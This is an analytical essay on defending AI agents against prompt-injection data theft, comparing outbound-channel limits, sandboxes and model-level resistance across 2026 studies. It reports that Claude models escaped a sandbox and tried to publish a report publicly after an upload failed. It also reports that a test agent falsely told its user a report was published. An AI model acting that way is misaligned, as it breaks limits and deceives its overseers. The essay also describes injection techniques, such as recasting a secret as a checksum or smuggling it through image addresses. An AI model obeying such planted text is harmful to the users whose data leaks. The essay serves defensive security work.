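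*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) can catch a badly matched plan earlier by checking CaMeL's program against the policies before any of it runs. If the program could break a policy, a checker finds the sequence of steps that would do so, and the model can use that sequence to repair the plan. This avoids wasted work, but the result depends on the quality of the policies.

Other failures would remain even with ideal policies. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, the developers of TypeGuard, another system of this kind, found that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". One such task is a request to follow whatever instructions a stranger has posted. The software can refuse it or ask for an endorsement. Asking for endorsements restores some of the lost tasks but measurably weakens security.

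### A coarser rule for a whole session

A firm that cannot label every document can apply a rule to the agent as a whole. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, until software can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
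- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session must not work unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or the operator needs another reliable way to check them.

The list resembles the lethal trifecta, but B and C are broader. Suppose an agent reads public bug reports and can delete files on a company's servers. If it cannot send data out, it does not meet Willison's conditions, but it still breaks Meta's rule because deleting a file changes the system's state. The Rule of Two therefore covers sabotage as well as theft, but it also restricts agents that could not leak anything.

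Meta gives an example for each pair. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's details (A and B) needs approval for bookings and may not visit URLs it has composed itself. This second restriction is a URL provenance rule and allows the same leaks as other such rules. A research assistant that browses freely (A and C) runs in a browser without the user's logins. A coding agent with access to internal systems (B and C) reads only material from authors the company trusts.

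The rule is easier to apply than labels because it requires answering three questions about an agent rather than labeling every value. It is also cruder, because an agent with all three properties needs supervision throughout, even when most of its messages contain nothing private. A label check could let those messages through. Meta does allow an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it can research on the open web first, then permanently lose its means of communication before it opens internal files.

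Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session, but if the agent has a memory, a saved note can carry an injection into that session, just as it can spread the lethal trifecta over two sessions. To apply the rule correctly, the software has to count the note as untrustworthy input, which requires a record of where the note came from.

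## Experiments that test both kinds of defence

To compare a hardened prompt with an allowlist, researchers have to run the same attack on the same agent and change only the defence. Most of the results so far come from separate tests, so they don't allow a direct comparison. Two studies from 2026 make this comparison for data theft, and several others from the same year test newer models or more realistic tasks.

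### One attack under nine conditions

Lan and colleagues ran a small open-weight model, qwen2.5:7b, as an agent on their own machine. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The agent's context already held a secret, and the page contained an instruction to send that secret to a server the researchers controlled. They varied where on the page the instruction was, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it had to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

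The agent contacted the server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%), but in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the reply to the user looked normal, so a safety check that reads only replies would have missed them.

But a run can contact the server without leaking data. When the instruction was to send the whole secret, 99% of runs contacted the server and 97% delivered secret data in the first request. When the instruction was to send it in pieces, 77% contacted the server, but only 26% delivered any part of the secret in the first request. Lan and colleagues define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all four pieces arrive, but don't include it in their results.

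Two of their other figures contradict each other. For secrets sent in pieces, they report a Leak@1 of 26.3% and a Leak@3 of 15.8%. But they define Leak@k as the share of runs in which sensitive data appears anywhere in the first k requests, so Leak@3 can never be lower than Leak@1.

To compare defences, they used one combination (instruction in the page body, no redirects, whole secret) and ran it 30 times per condition.

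| Defence | Agent tried to send | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters around web text | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect" filter | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

The hardened prompt told the model to treat web content as data and obey only the user, and it stopped 10 of the 30 attacks. Delimiters had no effect on their own, but adding them to the hardened prompt stopped three more attacks, which could be chance. With the allowlist, the model tried to leak the secret every time, and the software refused every request because the attacker's domain was not among the four permitted hosts.

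The zeros for the three filters are much weaker evidence. The "redirect" filter does not follow redirects, and the test included none. It blocks numerical addresses, eight domain endings, and paths containing words such as "steal", "leak" and "collect". The sample attack in the paper uses the path `/collect`, so an attacker could probably have got past the filter by renaming the path.

The keyword filter triggered in only 23.3% of runs. Lan and colleagues suggest this was because the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the secret, but a reformatted secret would have passed the filter and reached the server, and none did.

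The entropy filter blocks longer values that look random, with more than 4 bits of entropy per character. The paper suggests that the model avoided such values while the filter was active, but does not explain how the model could have known about the filter. The paper's sample key has only about 3.85 bits per character, so the filter would have let it through.

The test was also easy for the allowlist. The attacker's domain had "evil" in its name and was not on the list. Summarising a page requires no further requests, so there were no legitimate requests for the list to block. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could use a compromised site or an open redirect on a permitted site.

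### The same leak in different words

Rahman and Kim gave an agent a secret token, a rule against sending it anywhere except one trusted host, and a web page to summarise. The agent took one step, either sending data or finishing. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the token when the page was harmless and leaked it when the page was hostile.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, leaked nothing in 200 trials of ten kinds of plainly worded attack. The researchers then tried pages that presented the token as something the task required, such as a checksum or a configuration value, or that made the attacker's host look like the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the token in 64 of 160 trials (40%). That figure includes one page they had not reworded, and the rate was 46% without it. When they repeated the 160 trials, the overall rate was 32%.

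Small changes in wording greatly affected whether an attack worked. The researchers wrote five versions of the checksum attack and ran each ten times. The published averages imply that two versions always worked, one worked six times out of ten, and two never did. The researchers calculated that an attacker who tries three of the versions succeeds about 96% of the time. The same calculation for the configuration attack gives only 42%, because four of its five versions never worked. The 96% therefore applies to one mechanism that the researchers already knew to be effective.

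Finding a new mechanism was harder. Thirteen new pages leaked nothing in 130 trials. Some of the same ideas did work when the researchers added them to the successful checksum page, so an attacker who obtains one working page can adapt it. Calling the token a credential stopped the leak even on the checksum page, in all 20 trials.

They also compared defences on an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. One was SecAlign, a version of that model trained to ignore any instructions that appear in a separate input slot for untrusted text. The planner/reader split is a simple form of CaMeL. The reader is the model that summarises the page, and it never holds the secret.

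| Defence | Reworded attacks that leaked | Attacks with unforeseen encodings that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Separate slot, no special training | 38.8% | 6.7% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% | 16.7% |
| Destination allowlist | 0% | 0% |
| Planner/reader split | 0% | 0% |

SecAlign worked as designed on a standard injection of the kind it is trained to resist, complying in none of 20 trials, while the ordinary model complied in all 20. But its training covered only text tasks, and the 32.5% result shows that its protection did not carry over to tool calls.

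Rahman and Kim attribute the differences among the first three rows to run-to-run variation of about 13 points. The two GPT-4o runs they cite had 64 and 51 leaks out of 160, a difference of 13 trials but only 8 percentage points. The separate slot may therefore have made this agent worse, though one run per condition isn't enough to tell.

The planner/reader split completed 9 of 10 ordinary tasks (90%). With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The task also suited the design, because the plan did not depend on the page's content. The paper reports no leaks in 100 plainly worded attacks with this split, but elsewhere mentions one planner error in 100.

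A guard that searched outgoing data for the exact token helped very little when the attacks asked GPT-4o to encode the token: 56.7% leaked it without the guard and 50% with it. The improved guard, a scanner that undoes several encodings, stopped all of those leaks. It stopped none on three new encodings, where the leak rate was 33.3% with or without the guard. One of the three, a letter substitution, always leaked the token, and the other two never did.

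### What "0% by construction" means

Rahman and Kim say the allowlist's result of zero leaks holds *by construction*. Their test counts an outgoing request as a leak if it carries the secret to any host other than the trusted one, and the allowlist blocks all requests to such hosts. If the software works as specified, the test cannot record a leak, however many trials are run. The planner/reader split is similar, because a reader that never receives the secret can't disclose it.

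This kind of zero is valuable because it covers every wording and encoding, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas a model that refuses a thousand injections may still follow the next one. But the zero comes from the definition of the rule, so it doesn't show how well the rule works in a real product. Salesforce's software misread certain addresses, and Superhuman permitted a host where anyone can collect form submissions. A laboratory test with one channel and one trusted host would have missed both flaws.

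The result of zero also applies only to the one channel in the test, while a product that displays images, follows links and looks up host names has several channels.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests its rules independently of the model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already followed the injection. This sets P(F) to one. Exfiltration by email succeeded 90% of the time without the rules and never with them. The attempts that failed without the rules did so because the data was not yet in the agent's context. This is a good way to check that software enforces a rule, but it doesn't measure how often a firm's agent would make such a call or show whether the rule covers every route.

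### Results that favour the model

The same study provides some of the best evidence for model-level defences. Rahman and Kim put four of their hostile pages online and asked the ChatGPT product to summarise them. It did not leak the secret in any of the 48 valid trials, although GPT-4o had leaked on some of the same pages up to 100% of the time through the API. A different model, a filter or a stricter system prompt may have prevented the leaks, but the researchers could not tell which. They looked for the secret only in ChatGPT's reply and connected no outside services, so the test did not cover silent requests. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to 7.4%.

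A dedicated detector did equally well. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, whether each page contained an instruction to disclose, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged the eight reworded pages in all 80 checks, flagged the pages with instructions to use the three unforeseen encodings in all 30 checks, and never flagged a harmless page. But its prompt described the behaviour in advance, and nobody tried to hide the injection from the detector. Nasr and colleagues found detectors far less reliable once attackers adapted to them.

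Even the acting model could resist if its instructions were broad enough. A rule against signing, encoding, logging or sending the token "in any form" reduced leaks from 31.9% to zero in 120 trials. Without the words "in any form", the rate was 48.8%. These results give developers little reason to rely on such a rule, although it takes only a minute to add.

Better prompts also helped in a much larger study, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on long command-line tasks. On a set of attacks with high success rates, a hardened prompt cut average success from 58.2% to 14.3%, a far larger effect than in *Silent Egress*. Separate guard models reduced it only to about 44%. The attacks included sabotage and tampering with software packages as well as theft, and the hardened prompt reduced some models' useful work more than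 others'.

When a model already refuses the attack, an outside control may block legitimate actions without adding protection. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested a list of approved payees on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without any defence, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Flash in 20 pairings of a task with an injection. The list blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, and both models' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. With spotlighting, the model-level defence in this comparison, two attacks succeeded against Gemini.

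Refusal varied widely across other models and tasks, though. Fable 5 refused in all eight scenarios based on incidents with real agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in four each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three. A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous call in any of five runs. Kodathala's gateway blocked all of those calls because its policy denied the caller access to the tools involved. In another test, DeepSeek refused an instruction to exfiltrate data when the surrounding text was short, but followed it at all three longer lengths, from 4,000 to 48,000 tokens.

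### When the attacker can use the permitted destination

In both of the main studies, the attacker's server was not on the allowlist, which favoured the allowlist. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026), some tasks required a coding agent to upload a status report to an approved service, and some injections told the agent to send a secret to that same service. The agent used a local copy of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model. The researchers checked what the service had received and whether protected files had changed.

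Five configurations were tested on two sets of tasks. The guard examined the model's proposed tool calls, including their destinations. The sandbox had no network access. In the last two configurations, a relay outside the sandbox sent the requests the guard approved.

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, first set | Harmful attack runs, second set | Ordinary runs completed, first set | Ordinary runs completed, second set |
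|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and relay | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a search for lines from secret files | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented every observed harm, but it also blocked every legitimate upload. The relay restored both the uploads and the leaks because, as Singh and Srinivasa point out, the guard approved requests by destination without checking their contents. The search for secret lines stopped some leaks but missed two in which the agent sent the secret's value without the label that preceded it in the file.

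They then tried a stricter relay that accepted only a few exact versions of one public message. It blocked both attacks. It also blocked both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written a line break as a backslash followed by the letter *n*. After each of the four refusals, the agent told the user that it had published the report. A more tolerant version accepted both legitimate uploads and still blocked both attacks. The test was very small and used a single fixed message, whereas a real status report changes every time.

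The study also shows that a test can easily miss leaks and report a false zero. In a related experiment with encoded secrets, the automatic scorer found five leaks, and a later check found three more. Zeros from small samples are also less informative. No harm in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about 8%, and no harm in two runs is compatible with a rate as high as 78%.

Checks on what a request contains also mattered in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which tested attacks that tamper with the user's task. With GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, only checks on a tool call's arguments blocked any of the attacked calls, while lists of permitted tools blocked none. If Priya asks her assistant to send an invoice, for example, it needs the email tool, so a list of permitted tools cannot stop an injection that only changes the recipient.

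### Newer models and adaptive attackers

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran OpenClaw on a real server with working test accounts for email and chat. Across five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, between 10.7% and 29.6% of attacks succeeded, and instructions posted in group chats always worked. The researchers then combined an input filter with checks on tool calls. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this defence stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded and interrupted only 1% of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. This is encouraging, but the researchers had tailored the defence to the test, and the result for stopped attacks does not show how much each layer contributed.

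Label-based controls have also stopped attacks in tests with newer models. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks data as FIDES does, but offers the agent a permitted way to continue when it blocks a call. With GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, and the agents completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks. The runs repeated only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be.

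The same study tested FIDES in two setups on office tasks, and between 26% and 35% of attacks succeeded. The policies in these setups did not include the benchmark's rules on exact recipients and required approvals, so the comparison mostly shows that a control can enforce only the rules someone has written for it. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out because current models already resist its standard attacks without any defence.

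A fixed set of attacks is a weak test of both models and the controls outside them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the reported successes of systems such as CaMeL and FIDES come mostly from tests using attacks chosen in advance. An attacker who knows a system's rules would look for a harmful action that those rules allow.

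Researchers tested Progent, which checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a set of rules. On AgentDojo, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of the defence did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The researchers used only one hand-written template and did not test computer-optimised attacks, the kind that had broken many model-level defences.

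## Is closing the channel the more tractable half? The argument and the objections

A control is *tractable* if someone can state it exactly, enforce it with ordinary code, and test it without predicting what the model will do. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, has such a control. In May 2025 Willison described a leak in its chatbot, Duo. An instruction hidden in a public project could make Duo copy private code into the address of an image. GitLab fixed this with the function `isRelativeUrlWithoutEmbeddedUrls`. Judging by its name, the function requires an address in an answer to stay on GitLab's own site and not contain a second address. A programmer can test it on a thousand addresses without running the model.

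Nobody can say exactly which sentences the rule "ignore instructions from strangers" covers. Only a model can apply the rule, and the only way to test it is to run the model.

A tractable control may still be burdensome or insufficient. The definition also covers limits on private data and incoming text. "This assistant cannot open the mailbox" and "this assistant reads only mail from colleagues" are as exact as a limit on the outbound channel. The case for starting with the channel therefore depends on two claims. Limits outside the model must be more dependable than the model's own resistance, and limits on outgoing data must be less burdensome than limits on private data or incoming text. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

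### The argument

1. Injected instructions can take unlimited forms, so recognising them remains a matter of probability.
2. Data must leave through interfaces that the developer controls.
3. A rule at those interfaces can hold whatever the wording of the attack.
4. Vendors have usually repaired such leaks by closing the channel.

The argument depends on the other three premises, with the vendors' record as supporting evidence. Even if all three are true, it follows only that an effective rule exists. A rule that no data may ever leave would be effective, but it would ruin most products. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the product can still do its job under the rule, and this is its weakest premise.

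Nobody can be confident that a warning in the prompt will work every time, because nobody has an exact definition of an injection to program. The same office note can be an attack at one company and ordinary policy at another. Willison draws the same conclusion from the infinite number of possible phrasings, but that is not quite the reason, since a short program can recognise every valid web address and there are infinitely many of those too.

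Practitioners broadly accept this premise. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI. Bullen, who leads AI security at the payments company Stripe, writes in *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* (2026) that there is no deterministic defence.

Probabilistic protection might still be good enough. In September 2025 *The Economist* suggested that AI engineers learn from Victorian builders, who could not trust their iron and so built in redundancy. Willison, in *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, replied that 99% is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. This answers the analogy well, because nobody was searching Victorian bridges for the weakest beam. The reply is weaker if a model fails only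 once in several thousand attempts, particularly if the operator notices the attempts.

The argument for closing the channel assumes that data leaves through interfaces the developer controls, but the service that sends the data out may belong to someone else. Data has leaked through both Telegram's preview service and a company's name resolver. The developer does control what the agent passes to such services. OpenClaw's developers can't change Telegram, for example, but their software can send links with previews turned off. The assumption holds if it refers only to what the developer's software passes on.

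Developers also overlook exits they built themselves. In September 2025 Notion, a maker of software for shared notes and documents, released agents whose web-search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms. A researcher, Abi Raghuram, used hidden text in a PDF to make the agent "search" for an address that contained a client list. Willison suggested that the tool stop accepting addresses. The database itself was the exit in an attack on the MCP server of Supabase, a database provider. A malicious support ticket could make a developer's agent copy secret tokens into a message on the same ticket, where the attacker could read them. Supabase recommends a read-only mode, which closes this exit.

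The premise is weakest for agents that write and run their own code. *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)* (2026), a summary of a talk Bullen gave in March, reports that Stripe attaches rules to the tools it declares to its agents. An agent that writes code can bypass those tools and call the company's services directly. Stripe was building a proxy for all outbound connections from the agents' sandboxes so that it could apply the rules there, but had not finished it.

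A filter on outbound requests can apply the same rule however the injected instructions are worded. Stripe's *Smokescreen*, a proxy that carries most of the company's outbound traffic, compares the host in each request with a list of permitted hosts and refuses the rest. It also looks up the host's numerical address and refuses the request if the address belongs to an internal network. Neither check depends on the email that led to the request, so rewording the email doesn't help the attacker. This premise has the best experimental support of any in the argument, including the allowlist results in *Silent Egress*.

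The premise assumes that no text can change the rule. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can get a command past this check. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, where no component could grant an exception.

The rule must also be in force before any hostile content arrives. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project's settings file contained a command, which Claude Code ran before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads the file.

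Superhuman, Salesforce and Anthropic have all closed exfiltration routes since Willison described the pattern in a June 2025 essay. These repairs can be quick. Superhuman released its first patch four days after the flaw was reported, and no company could have made its model immune to injection in that time.

Still, this is weaker evidence than it seems. A vendor that receives a report about an image address will fix how its product handles image addresses, whether or not it thinks closing channels should be the priority. Each repair also closed only one route, and both Salesforce and Microsoft had to close another about a year later. Vendors can clearly close a known route, but there is far less evidence that anyone can close every route in a large product.

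### Limitless exits

In the same essay, Willison calls the ways a tool could send data out "almost limitless". If nobody can list all of those ways, or all the wordings of an injected instruction, closing the channel looks as hopeless as blocking the injection.

Outbound channels are easier to control than incoming text because a defender can list the few that should stay open and refuse everything else, including channels nobody has thought of. This approach doesn't work for incoming text. Priya's assistant would have to reject every sentence that nobody had approved in advance, so it could read hardly any of her mail.

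The reply works only if all outgoing data has to cross a single point. Code in a sandbox has such a point. An answer that appears in a browser, a phone app and a messaging service has at least three, and the developer may control only one or two of them. Data has also got past correctly enforced allowlists through the functions of permitted destinations.

### Agents that have to communicate

People use agents to send messages, book things and look things up, so closing the outbound channel may remove the functions they wanted. But in June, Willison (2026) said that of the three conditions for the attack, exfiltration is "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making a system far less useful.

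Bullen reached the same position by elimination. Stripe can't keep untrusted content out, because language models are useful partly for taking in all sorts of material. It can't withhold private data either, because many of its agents need support tickets and emails. That leaves restricting external communication. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that this restriction is easy to impose.

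The features missing from ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode give an idea of what users lose when the outbound channel is closed. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, recommends the mode for people whose identity, work or data puts them at elevated risk. Willison praised the mode but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined attacker.

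The best reply is that most work requires communication only with particular parties, so a firm can keep those channels and close others. Stripe built substitutes for the access it removed. Its agents search the web through an OpenAI service that returns stored pages. They reach outside tools through a central proxy called Toolshed, where Stripe can set rules, such as blocking edits to any Google Doc outside its own account.

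Bullen conceded that the search service makes nothing safer, because the data then goes to OpenAI instead. That seems too harsh, because although a search term containing a secret does reach OpenAI, the attacker receives nothing if the pages really come from storage.

### Deletion, payments and false answers

An agent hijacked by prompt injection can still delete files or pay a false invoice even if it cannot send data out. These harms require only untrusted content and a sensitive action, a combination Bullen calls the "lethal bifecta".

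This objection limits what closing the channel can achieve, but it isn't a reason to leave the channel open. The argument is about stolen data, and for many other harms a defender can write equally exact rules, such as a cap on payments or read-only access to a database. The objection does hold for false answers, because no ordinary program can check whether a summary is true. Phishing of the kind that Vissers and Van hamme demonstrated at Bunq would still work.

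Stripe requires a person to approve any agent action that changes its production systems or sends a message widely. To keep the number of interruptions manageable, Bullen suggests batching the approval requests and letting agents make reversible changes immediately, with an option to undo them.

Human approval may be a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session where one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People may be more careful with their own projects than in a paid study, but a firm that closes the channel and relies on confirmation dialogs for everything else should still expect to lose some files.

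### Missing controls and mixed suppliers

A rule protects only the apps that enforce it. According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT's macOS and iPhone apps both once lacked OpenAI's URL check. Rovo's switch for web search had a similar gap.

These gaps are at least easy to look for. A company can list its apps, request one forbidden address from each and see whether the request goes out. No number of refused injections can show that a model will always refuse them. The hard part is remembering to repeat the test whenever a new app or tool appears, and Stripe has partly automated this. It tags every service that contacts a language model, and a configuration check blocks any attempt to give a tagged service outside access until there has been a further review.

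Users who combine tools from several suppliers have a harder problem, because no supplier sees the whole combination. An employer can restrict the outbound channel with its own proxy, as Stripe does. Someone who installs a mail connector and a web connector at home has no one to do this for them, and Willison's only advice is to avoid the combination.

Suppliers can at least avoid combining all three conditions in one tool. Atlassian's MCP server could read tickets submitted by the public, read internal data and post replies that outsiders could see. Willison recommended that a person confirm such replies before the server posted them.

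### Models that find the gaps

Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* on 8 August that frontier models had proved "astonishingly effective" at finding ways through firewalls when their instructions appeared to come from a credible source. Willison planned to "double down" on finding a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, rather than ask for better firewalls.

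This is a notable shift of emphasis from someone who two months earlier had called exfiltration the easiest condition to restrict. Anthropic has seen similar behaviour with no attacker involved. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. In another case, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Anthropic's explanation is that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

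This objection weakens the argument most. A tester can check that a rule works as written without predicting what the model will do. But if the rule has a gap, the chance of a leak depends on whether the model finds it, so P(C | F) can rise when the operator installs a better model, even though the firewall is the same. A rule with no gaps would hold against any model. That is a realistic aim for a sandbox with no network access, but probably not for an agent with a shell and forty permitted hosts.

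### Other places to start

Withholding data or powerful tools is as tractable as closing the channel, and it also protects against outbound channels that nobody has listed. Anthropic notes that credentials kept out of the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is an attacker, a user or the model. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside its virtual machine and gives the machine a limited token, which Anthropic can revoke separately. Willison advises that if a coding agent has to see cloud credentials, they should belong to a non-production account with a strict spending limit.

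This works well for keys, because the agent needs the access a key provides, not the key itself, but it works badly when the task is about the private material. For example, an assistant can't summarize Priya's mail without reading it.

Cursor advised keeping untrusted text out, which Willison considers "pretty difficult" because an attacker has so many ways to get text in front of a model. Browser engineers faced the same choice earlier. Since 2019, the documentation for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, has included a Rule of 2, which allows code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Almost everything a browser handles comes from the internet, so its engineers usually have to give up one of the other two. Keeping untrusted text out is easier for an agent that reads only a firm's own manuals.

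The remaining option is to rely on more resistant models, and the case for it became much stronger in 2026. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode, with its probes and action classifier, ten times on each of 72 scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. With GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded under the comparable setting. This kind of protection also covers fraud and some destructive actions, and it leaves the agent free to use the web.

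Almost all of the resistance came from the models. With auto mode and its safeguards off, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models an average of 0.09% of the time, or in about two of 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. However, the attacks were developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and were not adapted to the models in the test. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks to find the classifier's weak points. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

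Willison wanted to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem, but asked for more independent confirmation. One worry was a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal step in running a project's tests. In March, Willison (2026) already trusted deterministic limits on files and network connections far more than auto mode.

Less than three weeks after the August post, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by Rehberger that got Claude Code to run a hostile program and reportedly works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the command that would have stopped it.

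A reader then pointed out that this wasn't really prompt injection, because the model had not followed any malicious instructions from the website, and Willison agreed. So the attack does not contradict the 0 out of 720 figure, but it shows that a model can resist every injection and still run a program that steals files. A limit on network access would apply to the program too, and Rehberger recommends one, along with a sandbox, monitoring, and keeping credentials away from the agent.

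Anthropic recommends using both approaches. It advises developers to contain the agent first and then steer the model's behaviour, and it describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox that cannot replace one. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when a tight sandbox would limit the agent's usefulness too much.

### Three deployments

How much it costs depends on the job. Suppose Priya's firm is considering three products.

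| Deployment | Private data | Untrusted text | Possible ways out | Cheapest condition to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document summariser with no network access | The uploaded document | The same document | Images and links in the summary | External communication |
| Email assistant | The mailbox | Mail from strangers | Web pages, images, links, replies | External communication when it reads; private data when it replies |
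| General browser agent | Logged-in accounts and saved memories | Any page it opens | Any address or form | Private data |

**The document summariser** reads contracts that suppliers send. It needs nothing from the internet, so it loses almost no function when external communication is removed. Hackread's *You can't patch your way out of prompt injection*, by the head of AI engineering at a legal-research company, describes a similar arrangement in which an agent that summarises an uploaded filing can read only that filing and has no open channel to the public internet. Priya's firm also has to display the summary as plain text, or her browser could send the data by loading an image. A hostile contract can still make the summary leave out a penalty clause.

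**The email assistant** does two jobs, and the best condition to remove differs between them. It can summarise mail without opening web pages or showing remote images and links, so external communication is again the least disruptive condition to remove. Priya loses some convenience, such as a summary of an article that a colleague has sent her.

Replies are harder to secure because the stranger is now a legitimate recipient. A list of approved addresses either blocks the reply or allows it even if it contains the payroll password. Here it is easier to remove the private data. The software can start a separate process that has access only to the conversation it is answering. If the stranger has already seen all the messages in that conversation, an injected reply can't reveal anything new. Some replies need a fact from elsewhere, such as a price agreed with another supplier. Priya can add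 that herself, and she can judge one price much more easily than an encoded web address.

**The general browser agent** has to open sites that nobody chose in advance, and much of what it reads comes from strangers. A provenance rule reduces how much can leak through addresses, but the agent also has to fill in forms with text it composes itself. Closing the channel would disable most of the product. It is easier to remove the private data by running the agent in a fresh browser profile with no logins and no memories of earlier conversations. If Priya wants to compare printer prices, she loses hardly anything, though her visits will still reveal to the sites what she is looking for.

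If the agent must also buy the printer, the firm can give it an account at one shop and a card with a low limit. But if Priya wants it to read her mail, use the firm's bank account and search the open web, all in one session, none of the conditions is easy to remove, and closing the channel is not the more tractable half. The firm would depend on the model's resistance to injected instructions and on Priya's attention to each approval. Willison, who said in October 2025 that he was "deeply skeptical" of the whole category of browser agents, would presumably advise her not to use it.
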